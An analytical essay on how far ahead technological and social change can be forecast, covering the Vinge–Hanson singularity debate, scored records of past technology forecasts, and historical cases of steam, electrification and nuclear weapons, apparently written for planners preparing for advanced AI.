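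In his paper, Vinge argues both that events will come very fast and that humans will be unable to understand them. Only the second argument implies a wall beyond which people cannot predict. If events were merely fast, someone could still work out some of them slowly, years beforehand. A wall requires that humans be unable to understand what follows however long they think about it. Vinge supports this mainly with an analogy to how little animals understand about humans.

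Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) presents comments from thirteen people, along with Vinge's answers. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that very rapid change, superintelligence and unpredictability are separate claims, and that the first two could be true without the third. He also thought people should notice how strong the third claim is. If nobody could know anything about what comes after superintelligence, nobody could know which actions today would make it go better, and there would be no point in trying.

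Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligent civilisation would probably spread outward through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several superintelligent agents competed, forecasters could use economics to predict some of what they did. He also expected a superintelligence to keep the values its makers gave it, so a forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out what sort of world each would lead to.

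The prediction about values is the most useful of these to a planner and also the least reliable. It holds only if the makers give the system the values they intended. Both camps in the *Common Ground* article agree that nobody has yet solved how to do this, and Bostrom recognised that a serious mistake could prevent it. If the values could be almost anything, the list becomes too long to use. Bostrom also conceded that even someone who knew the system's values might not be able to calculate what kind of world would best satisfy them.

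In his reply, Hanson disputed the claim, sometimes made, that humans would understand a superintelligence about as well as goldfish understand humans. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem unable to think abstractly about anything. Humans can, and they have computer science, psychology and biology to help them think about unfamiliar minds. Groups of people also already understand things that no single member does. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people look, as it usually does.

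In *Finale*, the closing chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson replied to some readers of his drafts who thought people can foresee the social effects of technology in a world like ours, but not the behaviour of creatures substantially smarter than we are. He answered that, if this were true, social scientists should be worse at predicting smart people than other people, and especially bad at predicting anyone smarter than a typical social scientist. He thinks this is false. Intelligence can even make behaviour easier to predict. If the same share sells for £10 in one market and £12 in another, an economist can be confident that clever traders will close the gap, even if she couldn't do the trading herself.

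This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence alone makes behaviour unpredictable, but it is weaker against Vinge's strongly superhuman minds. Economists have observed traders for centuries, and even the cleverest trader has a human body, a human lifespan and one stream of attention. Vinge's minds could merge with their competitors, and nobody has observed a mind that can do that.

The animal analogy is also weaker than it seems. In the mailing-list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that insects predict some human behaviour in as much detail as they need. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and cockroaches thrive in human houses. People might likewise draw a few simple, correct conclusions about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts. But insects got their instincts from an enormous number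 of encounters with large animals, in which most of those that guessed wrong died, while humans would be meeting superintelligence for the first time. Planners also need to foresee changes more like a meadow being turned into a car park, which a butterfly cannot predict even if it can dodge a net.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew it would try to win but couldn't predict its exact moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the more powerful we think a chess program is, the surer we are of the final result and the less sure we are of the next move. If a superintelligence had a known goal and no serious opponents, a forecaster might therefore be able to predict the outcome but not the steps leading to it.

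Both conditions matter. If two equally strong programs play each other, a forecaster who knows that both are playing to win still can't predict which of them will. The rules of chess also limit what can happen. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. An AI system acting in the wider world might have no such limit, or none that people could identify beforehand.

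Vinge conceded much in his answers. He restated his claim to say that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson and was relying on intuition, though he still leaned towards the stronger claim. He had also come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, and might simply receive extraordinarily good hunches from the rest of the mind. If so, people could imagine such a mind fairly well.

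Hanson accepted the milder wording, which left him and Vinge disagreeing mainly about pace. In *Singularity*, a post to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of further development could produce a world we can hardly imagine. Vinge expected that much change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson took him to be arguing that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and found that history fits this poorly. Progress sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while human brains ran at the same speed. Over the following decades, computers became vastly faster but the pace of progress hardly changed.

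Finney replied that computers might not affect progress much until they passed some threshold, and that there might still have been too little computing power in 1998 to matter. AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of building their successors, so his reply looks stronger today than Hanson's second objection. But it doesn't establish how large the acceleration will be, and the available arguments don't require us to assume an absolute limit on prediction as well. Very fast change and unfamiliar minds would be enough to make most details unpredictable.

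### Distant states that may be easier to describe

Foresight doesn't always get worse with distance, so a planner can't simply ignore everything beyond the point where prediction becomes hard. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the example of a traveller. It may be very hard to say where she will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to say that she will have reached her destination after five.

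The example works because the traveller corrects her own mistakes, taking the next train if she misses one. The same idea applies to a quantity that receives a random push of typical size 1 each year. With nothing to pull it back, it will typically be about 4.5 away from its starting point after twenty years and 10 after a century. If it also loses half of its distance from some resting level each year, it will typically be only about 1.2 away from that level, however long one waits. So a forecaster who has found a strong pull, and knows where it leads, can ignore most of what happens on the way.

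Physical limits are the most reliable example. An economy that grew by 2% a year for ten thousand years would multiply by about 10⁸⁶, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Unless people come to value each atom vastly more than they do now, growth will have slowed by then. We can predict this confidently without knowing what growth will be in 2035.

Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Forecasters can already identify some of these capabilities by working out from established physics what machines could do, even if nobody can build them yet. But Bostrom adds that having a capability doesn't determine how people will use it, or whether they will use it at all. The results may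 also depend on which technologies come first, and on laws, culture and luck. For example, forecasters can calculate from physics that sunlight could supply far more energy than the world now uses, but they can't use physics to predict who will own the solar panels.

Competition might also make some features of later phases predictable. In the interview with Wright, Hanson calls it one of the most robust guides to strange worlds, since living things have competed for billions of years. Competitors that last will need some way to sense their surroundings, remember things and choose what to do. The more capable ones will think about their rivals' plans, so game theory should describe some of their behaviour. Groups of them will need ways to coordinate. If firms can copy a worker cheaply and the copies compete for jobs, pay will tend to fall towards the cost of running a copy, whatever the copies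 think about.

Lock-in makes the future predictable because whatever is in place will mostly stay in place. A simple example is an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue one. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls always settles, but before the first draw, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After a hundred draws, an onlooker can predict the final share to within about ten percentage points. A forecaster at the start of a transition may likewise be fairly sure that some arrangement of power or law will become permanent without having any idea which.

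Predictions of the far future based on competition can also be the opposite of those based on lock-in, even when both are made with equal confidence. Hanson allows that competition could weaken, and Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might not be several independent agents after superintelligence arrived. If one company, government or AI system defeats all its competitors, its preferences will matter more than competitive pressures, and it could set wages at whatever level it wants. Which prediction is right depends on the years in between, which are hard to foresee.

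### What a planner can do with such predictions

Knowing roughly where things will end up can help the labour planner reject bad plans. For example, a pension scheme might stay solvent only if the economy grows by 30% a year for a century. The economy would then be about 250 billion times its present size, so she can reject the scheme without a growth forecast. Competition gives her a similar reason to distrust a plan that relies on employers keeping expensive workers out of kindness after their rivals have let theirs go.

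She can also look at several possible end states and ask what would lead to one rather than another. In the urn, the first few draws have the most influence on the result. If a country's early rules about who may own AI systems work the same way, they deserve more of her attention than their immediate effects on jobs would suggest. But she would need some evidence that the rules will be hard to change.

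Knowing that growth must eventually slow doesn't tell a government when it will slow or how its citizens will fare in the meantime. That knowledge can help the government prepare for the eventual outcome, but it can't settle whether to open a nursing college in 2031, because that decision depends on conditions along the way.

Bostrom argues that planners can't give up on prediction and rely on learning and adapting quickly, as some people recommend, because that also requires prediction. Learning from experience helps only if the lessons will still apply, and somebody has to judge which institutions will adapt well. He suggests working on conditional predictions of what will result if someone does a certain thing. As with the insurance against falling wages, the planner doesn't always need a date for these. For example, if her country still gets most of its revenue from taxing wages when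 wages collapse, it will run short of money just as its citizens need help.

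## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Scoring old forecasts can test whether foresight fails as the world changes. Researchers have scored several collections, some with forecasts for fifty years ahead, and report overall success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as success, so a planner using one of these figures needs to know how the researchers calculated it.

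### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) assessed how accurate the list had been.

Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate each prediction from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 something that might still happen, a 4 a plain mistake, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" He counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were. The best-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst-rated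 included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

The 45% is only a rough figure, because this scale mixes whether a thing happened with how impressive it was to predict it. If four judges give an item a 1 and the other four a 3, it averages exactly 2 and passes, although half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. An item that gets a 2 from seven judges and a 3 from one averages 2.125 and fails, even though seven of the eight think it has happened.

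About 80% of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to the steady gains in capability and falling costs that computing and communication already showed in 1967, which forecasters could extend. Forecasters had no similar cost trend to extend for hibernation.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading, that they meant only that each item had a good chance. He rejects it because they followed the list of 100 with 25 "less likely" possibilities, for which they would have accepted odds as favourable as five to one, a probability of 83%. They must therefore have thought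 the items on the main list even likelier.

A reader could still have used the list if they had known that "very likely" in it meant a chance of about 45%. But nobody could have learned this from the list itself until around 2000, when the forecasts were no longer needed.

### Weapons for 2020

Forecasters of military technology seem to have done much better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare, nearly all for 2020, from five sources published in the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each forecast had come true, and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76.

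The scientists counted a technology as having arrived if someone in any technologically advanced country had built a complete system and proved it in tests, put one on sale, or used one, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti ignored how widely armies had adopted it, because adoption depends on wars and politics. They were therefore testing forecasts of capability, the earliest of the three phases that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. For the labour planner, the equivalent would be a forecast that some company will have a working robot nurse by 2045, which could come true while people still staffed every ward in her country.

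Kott and Perconti dropped forecasts too vague to judge, which may have raised the accuracy score by removing some of the worst ones. They also deleted qualifications, so that "X may be available if research on Z succeeds" became "X will be available", which can only have lowered it.

Forecasts about information technology (sensing, electronic warfare and command systems) again did better, averaging 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. The lowest-scoring category, at 0.50, was weapons fired at targets in plain sight. But two of its nine forecasts were that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, and two others were that aircraft would carry them. At most one forecast in each contradictory pair could come fully true, so part of the low score reflects disagreement among the forecasters that a planner could have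 noticed in the 1990s.

Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts pointed to promising and active areas of research. This is a much weaker test, since a forecast of fusion power would have passed it for decades even though fusion has supplied no electricity to the grid.

### Inventions and their effects

Planners usually care more about how an invention will affect society than about whether it will exist. The best evidence on how these two kinds of forecast differ comes from three science fiction writers.

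In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky describes a project he gave to the consultancy Arb Research. He wanted forecasters who had thought seriously about technology but hadn't become famous for being right, and he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and hired people to help score them. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed they looked as far ahead as the same author's dated predictions did on average. Karnofsky then considered only predictions for thirty or more years ahead.

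Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions and for the purely technological ones, so the figures for the rest are found by subtraction. The table leaves out predictions that the scorers found ambiguous.

| Writer | Correct about what technology could do | Correct about its economic or cultural effects |
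|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself. The gap was largest for Asimov, and leaving out his ambiguous predictions doesn't explain it. If those were all counted as wrong, he would still have been right in 48% of his predictions about technology and 28% of those about effects.

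One likely reason is that a forecast of an effect is right only if the invention arrives and people then respond to it as the forecaster expected. In 1964 Asimov predicted large solar power stations in the desert, and Scientific American attributes their slow arrival to economic and political obstacles rather than the technology. Effects may also be harder to score, and the writers may have taken more risks in predicting them, so the sixteen-point difference isn't a precise measure of how much harder effects are to predict.

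Kott and Perconti summarise two smaller records that are more encouraging about social change. In 1981 a group of forecasters predicted which of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years. They said nine would and nine wouldn't, and they were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. TechCast, a forecasting project, predicts the year in which a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, and it has reported average errors of one to three years on forecasts made ten years ahead. This is good evidence that people can sometimes foresee adoption, at least of technologies that already exist in some form. But even if we know that 30% of firms will use a machine, we still don't know what will happen to the people who used to do its work.

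### How accuracy changes with distance

Comparing Asimov's fifty-year forecasts with the military forecasters' twenty-year ones doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effects of skill and subject. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions allow a better comparison, because in 1999 he made one set for 2009 and another for 2019. Karnofsky reports that about as many of the 2009 predictions turned out true or weakly true as false or weakly false, but that among the 2019 predictions, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. The longer-range predictions may also have been bolder, which would account for some of the fall in accuracy.

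Fye and co-workers found a steeper fall in a 2013 study, according to Kott and Perconti. About 38% of technology forecasts succeeded when they looked up to ten years ahead, but only 14% did at eleven years or more. Each forecast named a year, and it counted as a success if the event happened before or after that year by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010, for example, succeeded only if the event happened between 2004 and 2016.

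Kott and Perconti would have counted the same forecast as a success, since they asked only whether the technology had arrived by the date. This difference in scoring probably explains much of the gap between 14% and 76%. Which figure is more relevant depends on the decision. A college that trains people to maintain a new machine loses money if the machine comes twelve years late, and misses most of the demand if it comes twelve years early. If the ministry sets up an insurance fund now, it needs to know only whether the event will happen while the policy runs.

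The most careful long-range study is about politics. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also gave probabilities that particular borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate.

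Each forecast's score was the square of the gap between the probability given and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders, the two groups did about the same, with specialists averaging 0.097 and the others 0.092. Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead on both subjects, but about two and a half times as fast on borders.

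Over 10 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists clearly beat a rule that always predicted no change. They also beat a rule based on how often change would occur, though not where. No real forecaster could have had that information in advance. So some things in world politics can be foreseen 25 years ahead.

But the evidence is limited. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, the organisers rushed them, and 65% of their answers were zero. The positive cases come from three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Most borders and most countries' nuclear status also did not change during the period the study covers. A specialist who knows which few countries are likely to change has a great advantage then, but might have much less of one if an intelligence explosion changed what it takes to build a weapon.

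### The recent record on AI

There are few old forecasts about advanced AI to check. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses, since without them nobody can tell how far to trust the forecasting methods. For now, short-range forecasts are the best available test of those methods.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it describes events almost month by month. It predicted clumsy AI agents in 2025, AI that noticeably speeds up AI research in early 2026, systems better than the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project said that its forecast through 2026, less than two years ahead, was much better grounded than the rest, partly because 2026 was closer and partly because it expected AI's effects on the world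 to start compounding in 2027.

When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A July 2026 note put it at "more like 75%". If everything in the scenario were delayed in proportion, the superhuman programmers would arrive around March 2028 at 65% of the predicted pace, or November 2027 at 75%. The delay could easily be longer. In the scenario, each year's AI speeds up the next year's research, so an early shortfall should also slow later progress.

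Other forecasters have erred in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A planner who relied on *AI 2027* alone would have prepared too early for 2025, while one who relied on the median expert would probably have prepared too late. It would have been better to treat the two forecasts as the ends of a range and check which plans worked at both ends.

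Neither result is strong evidence of how accurately the later phases can be forecast. *AI 2027* has been graded on the part its authors thought easiest to predict. Benchmarks measure capability, so the Forecasting Research Institute's experts could correct their benchmark forecasts completely and still be wrong about employment.

### Setting a horizon from a record

How far ahead a planner can rely on forecasts depends on the forecaster's record and on how accurate a forecast must be to justify acting on it. Suppose a ministry can prepare a training course for £4 million, and the course will be worth £10 million if a certain technology arrives by the forecast date and nothing if it doesn't. The ministry should go ahead if the chance of arrival by that date is above 40%. If its forecaster has Kurzweil's record, a ten-year forecast is right about half the time, which is enough to justify the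 course, but a twenty-year forecast is right only about a quarter of the time, which is not. The horizon for this decision is therefore somewhere between ten and twenty years. If the course cost £2 million, the chance would only need to be above 20%, so both forecasts would justify it and the horizon would be further away with the same forecaster.

The record should also come from the right kind of forecast. If the course cost £8 million, the ministry would need a forecast with an 80% chance of being right. On Kott and Perconti's figures, a forecast about information technology would meet that threshold, but one about vehicles would not. However, their figures are for technologies existing somewhere, and a course needs employers who use them.

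A forecaster can also have a high success rate without any foresight. In the nuclear study, someone who predicted no change for every country over 25 years would have been right in 37 of 42 cases (88%) but would have missed every new nuclear power. Success rates therefore mean little unless they are compared with those of a simple method, such as assuming no change or extending the trend. Tetlock and colleagues made such comparisons, but neither Kott and Perconti nor Albright did, so it is hard to say how much more their forecasters foresaw than any informed person would have guessed.

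Karnofsky thinks the general record of forecasting is good enough to take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. He observes that people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right, and that recent work on forecasting AI involves far more effort than a novelist's guesses. This is a reasonable argument for preparing, because a one in three chance of something enormous deserves attention. It is a much weaker argument for any particular preparation, which may depend on several forecasts being right at once.

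### What a record can hide

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser describes looking for a good record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and finding little he could learn from. He commissioned a new study from the researchers who produced the 14% figure, but its results were also hard to interpret.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that beats people at chess would count. The forecast came true in the 1990s if chess is enough, but not if the machine must also hold a conversation. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1967 was for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but researchers found two sources that disagreed, and one counted only those aged 15 and over.

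Vagueness distorts scoring most when the scorers already know what happened. Another forecast from 1964 predicted "wide access" to a central store of data between 1971 and 1991. A modern reader is tempted to mark it correct because of the internet, but the forecaster may have meant something like a large public library. Hindsight also affects how difficult a prediction seems. Clarke said in 1964 that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb's scorers first rated this prediction as difficult but later lowered the rating, which Karnofsky thinks was a mistake. People who have always had mobile phones may find it hard to judge how difficult the prediction was in 1964.

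People also tend to remember the forecasters who succeeded. If a thousand people each make ten predictions by tossing a coin, about eleven of them will get at least nine right, and fifty years later those eleven are the ones known for seeing the future. Karnofsky avoided much of this bias by choosing writers for their fiction. Kott and Perconti reduced it by searching for everything published in one decade about one year, but they still had to leave out works with too few technical details.

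The studies of technology share a more serious gap, because they start from what forecasters wrote and so cannot count what nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as wrongly predicting one. Suppose that 62 of their 81 forecasts came true, but that another 62 equally important military technologies that none of the forecasts had predicted also appeared by 2020. The forecasters would have foreseen half of what happened, but their score would still be about 0.76. The missing half could matter more to a planner, who would have made no preparations for it.

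The records also cover relatively little change in the world, as measured by economic growth. If the economy doubles every fifteen years, as Hanson estimates for the industrial era, it doubles just over twice in the 33 years covered by Kahn and Wiener's forecasts and a little over three times in the fifty years covered by Asimov's. Forethought's middle period ends after hundredfold growth, which takes between six and seven doublings. None of these studies shows how forecasters perform across that much change, and extrapolating their error rates that far would carry the uncertainty of any long-range forecast.

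## What contemporaries foresaw of steam, electricity and nuclear weapons

Readers can compare what early writers expected of steam, electricity and nuclear weapons with what happened, and ask whether anyone acted in time, but they cannot calculate a success rate like Albright's or Tetlock's from this writing.

### Steam and the end of growth

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo were the leading economists of their time, and they lived in Britain, where the industrial revolution began. All three expected growth to end in a stationary state in which most people would stay poor. Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engine first went into use at a British colliery and ironworks. Malthus published his essay on population in 1798, and Ricardo published his *Principles* in 1817.

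They had good reasons. The historian Wrigley (2003) calls the economies they knew "organic", because nearly everything people made came from plants or animals and so depended on the land's yield. As the population grew, farmers had to use poorer soil or work the good soil harder, and each extra bushel cost more to produce than the last. Malthus added that unchecked population grows by multiplication, while food grows at best by addition. If both double in the first 25 years, after a century there are 16 times as many people but only five times as much food.

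Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a review of one of Wrigley's books, reports his argument that earlier industrial advances, notably in the Netherlands, had ended much as these economists described. A careful forecaster in 1800 would have looked for past cases, found the Dutch one, and concluded that Britain's growth would stop too.

Coal broke this pattern because smelting with it did not require woodland. Making twice as much iron with charcoal took twice as much woodland, on land that could not then be ploughed. Making more iron with coal meant digging deeper pits, and steam engines could pump the water out. Output could therefore go on doubling every half-century or less. In an article for VoxEU, Wrigley says that the best-informed people of the time had "firmly dismissed" this possibility.

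Ricardo did better at foreseeing a nearer and smaller effect. In 1821 he added a chapter on machinery to his book, withdrawing his earlier view and arguing that machines could leave workers worse off. Over the next thirty years, Britain's handloom weavers lost most of their trade to power looms.

He also based useful advice on the wrong forecast. He wanted Parliament to let in cheap foreign grain so that farmers wouldn't have to cultivate the poorest land, which he expected would delay the stationary state. Cheap grain was worth having even though the forecast was wrong, but Parliament restricted imports in 1815 and didn't open the market until 1846, more than twenty years after his death.

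This case counts against the view that people can forecast the early phase of a transition. All three economists wrote during that phase, about a country they knew thoroughly, and missed the most important fact about it, which was that a transition had begun. Planners can't prepare for the early phase if they don't know they are in it. However, growth was still slow in the economists' lifetimes, so most of what they failed to foresee came later.

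### Electricity in the factory

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the next year. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used engineers' talks and articles from the period to find out what they expected.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and every shaft turned all day even if only one machine was working. At first, engineers saw the electric motor mainly as a substitute for the steam engine and argued about which cost less to run. In 1891 Louis Bell reported that electricity was usually cheaper for plants that needed little power.

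Forecasts of lower coal bills came true, but the savings were small. A factory that gave each group of machines its own electric motor typically used 20 to 25% less coal. Since fuel for power was at most about 3% of the cost of a product, this saved less than 1% of total costs.

The larger gains came when owners removed the shafts altogether and put a motor on each machine, which was called unit drive. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, and extend a building without rehanging shafts. In 1895 a speaker at an engineers' meeting predicted that small electric cranes would transform the handling of materials. By 1901 F. B. Crocker of Columbia University was reporting that factories often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that even very small machines would "soon"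 have their own motors.

Contemporaries were right about electricity's effect but expected it too early. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving American factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the most common method only around the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that for about three decades manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it, then over 5% a year faster from 1919 to 1929.

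The economic historian David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, had already used this delay to suggest why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s. By about 1900, he wrote, farsighted engineers had pictured electrified factories, shops and homes, but only 3% of American homes had electric light. Electric motors in factories and electric lighting in homes took roughly two more decades to reach 50% adoption.

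The wait had several causes. The old factories still worked, so it didn't pay to replace them. Toolmakers had to redesign machines they had built for belts. Cheap power from regional utilities arrived only after about 1914. David and Wright add that labour became expensive. More than a million Europeans a year had been arriving in the United States until the First World War interrupted immigration, and new laws then kept most of them out. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier.

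An engineer in 1900 could have predicted that old factories would stay in use and that tools would need redesigning, but could hardly have foreseen a world war and an immigration law. Electrification therefore gives some support to the rival view that chance events spoil many forecasts, regardless of how the technology develops.

It is also hard to say how much of the surge came from the motors. The factory-by-factory census records no longer exist, so *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) uses state reports on North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926. Devine points out that the engineers who argued for unit drive were probably well ahead of ordinary practice, so Crocker and Dunn's views shouldn't be taken as what most people expected.

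A few firms acted early. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with workshops in six wings, a layout that would have been very difficult to power from shafts. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them free. Most owners of working steam plants waited, and many were probably right to. An owner who believed Dunn in 1904 and scrapped a sound plant would have had trouble finding machine tools made for motors, and might have had to generate his own electricity.

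### Electricity and the city

By the 1920s, many prominent Americans expected electricity to spread industry out. Steam power had to be used close to the engine, which had drawn workers into large factories and towns, but wires could carry electric power over long distances. Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* collects their predictions. Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, told his legislature in 1925 that electric power would reverse the concentration of industry and the growth of slums. The writer Lewis Mumford expected industrial leadership to pass from the coal countries to Asia, Africa and South America, which had more water power.

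Henry Ford acted on the idea. By 1924 he had opened small water-powered factories in Michigan villages, with 17 men making screws and carburettor parts at one and 350 making valves at another. He let the workers off at planting and harvest so that they could farm. The village factories probably lost money, if unused property and unfinished projects are counted.

Builders used electricity for the lifts and lighting that made tall buildings practical, and cities used it for underground railways. Power lines brought electricity from remote areas into growing cities. Invention & Technology blames the forecasters for assuming that society would adapt to the technology, when people with money and influence in the cities adapted it to their own purposes.

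These forecasters were partly right. After 1945 many American factories and families left the inner cities, partly because single-storey electrified factories needed cheap land. But they went to suburbs full of cars, and few of the workers took up farming. Pinchot was also right that electricity would enter every part of daily life. Like the three science fiction writers with their inventions, he foresaw how far electricity would spread much better than what people would do with it.

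Electric power had been on sale for over forty years when Pinchot spoke, yet he and Mumford predicted its effects less accurately than the engineers of 1895 had. The engineers were predicting how their own customers would use a machine they understood. Pinchot and Mumford's predictions depended on how voters, landlords, employers and utilities would respond to one another, and thirty more years of experience with motors didn't help them predict this.

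### Nuclear weapons

In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London, realised that a chain reaction might be possible. If a neutron that struck an atom released two more, each could strike another atom, and the energy released would grow very fast. Nobody knew of an element that would behave this way. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had just told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine".

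Szilard applied for patents on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned one to the British navy to keep it secret. After chemists in Berlin split uranium in late 1938, he asked physicists in America and France not to publish their measurements of the neutrons released. A group in Paris published in April 1939 anyway, and American physicists didn't organise a general system for holding back papers until 1940. Szilard also helped write the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that a nuclear bomb might be possible.

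Leo Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb twelve years before anyone built one. His more immediate fear, which made him hurry, was a German bomb, but the German project didn't get far.

In June 1945 Szilard and six other scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory tried to tell the American government what the bomb would lead to. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science and Russia was so large that it was unlikely to lack uranium. Without an international agreement, an arms race would begin no later than "the morning after our first demonstration". Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level.

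The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and a hydrogen bomb of the advanced American type in November 1955, a little over ten years after Hiroshima. Its stockpile stayed smaller than the American one until the 1970s.

Franck and colleagues wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before it considered using one on Japan. They saw good reason not to use the bomb at once, even if they were wrong about the chances of international control. If control was possible, they argued, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it needed. If it wasn't, the United States should delay showing anyone that the bomb worked, to lengthen its lead.

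The report, dated eight weeks before Hiroshima, didn't stop the attack. Talks on international control failed the following year. Vaynman (2005), of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that the problems of controlling nuclear material and restraining the arms race were still unresolved.

Some of the Franck Report's worst errors concerned the near future. In June 1945 it said that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be ten years away, but the first test, five weeks later, was about that powerful. In March 1954, still within those ten years, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb equal to 15 million tons, 750 times as much. The report also doubted that Americans would support using the bomb first if they understood its effects, because polls had shown opposition to poison gas. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, about 85% approved of the atomic bombings, though few of them can have known much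 about radiation.

The authors also expected nuclear arsenals to be less stable than they have been so far. They feared that a country with fewer bombs would be tempted to strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities, and that the United States would struggle to retaliate by air. If the arms race went ahead, they saw no protection except scattering industry and big-city populations so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. They admitted this would be staggeringly difficult, but wanted experts to start studying it at once.

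The government never scattered the cities, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. From 1960, submarines carried missiles that an enemy couldn't easily destroy in a surprise attack, which made retaliation much more certain than the scientists had supposed. But historians still disagree about how much of the peace was due to luck. If the chance of nuclear war was, for example, 30%, the fact that it didn't happen doesn't show that the warning was mistaken.

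### How the cases compare

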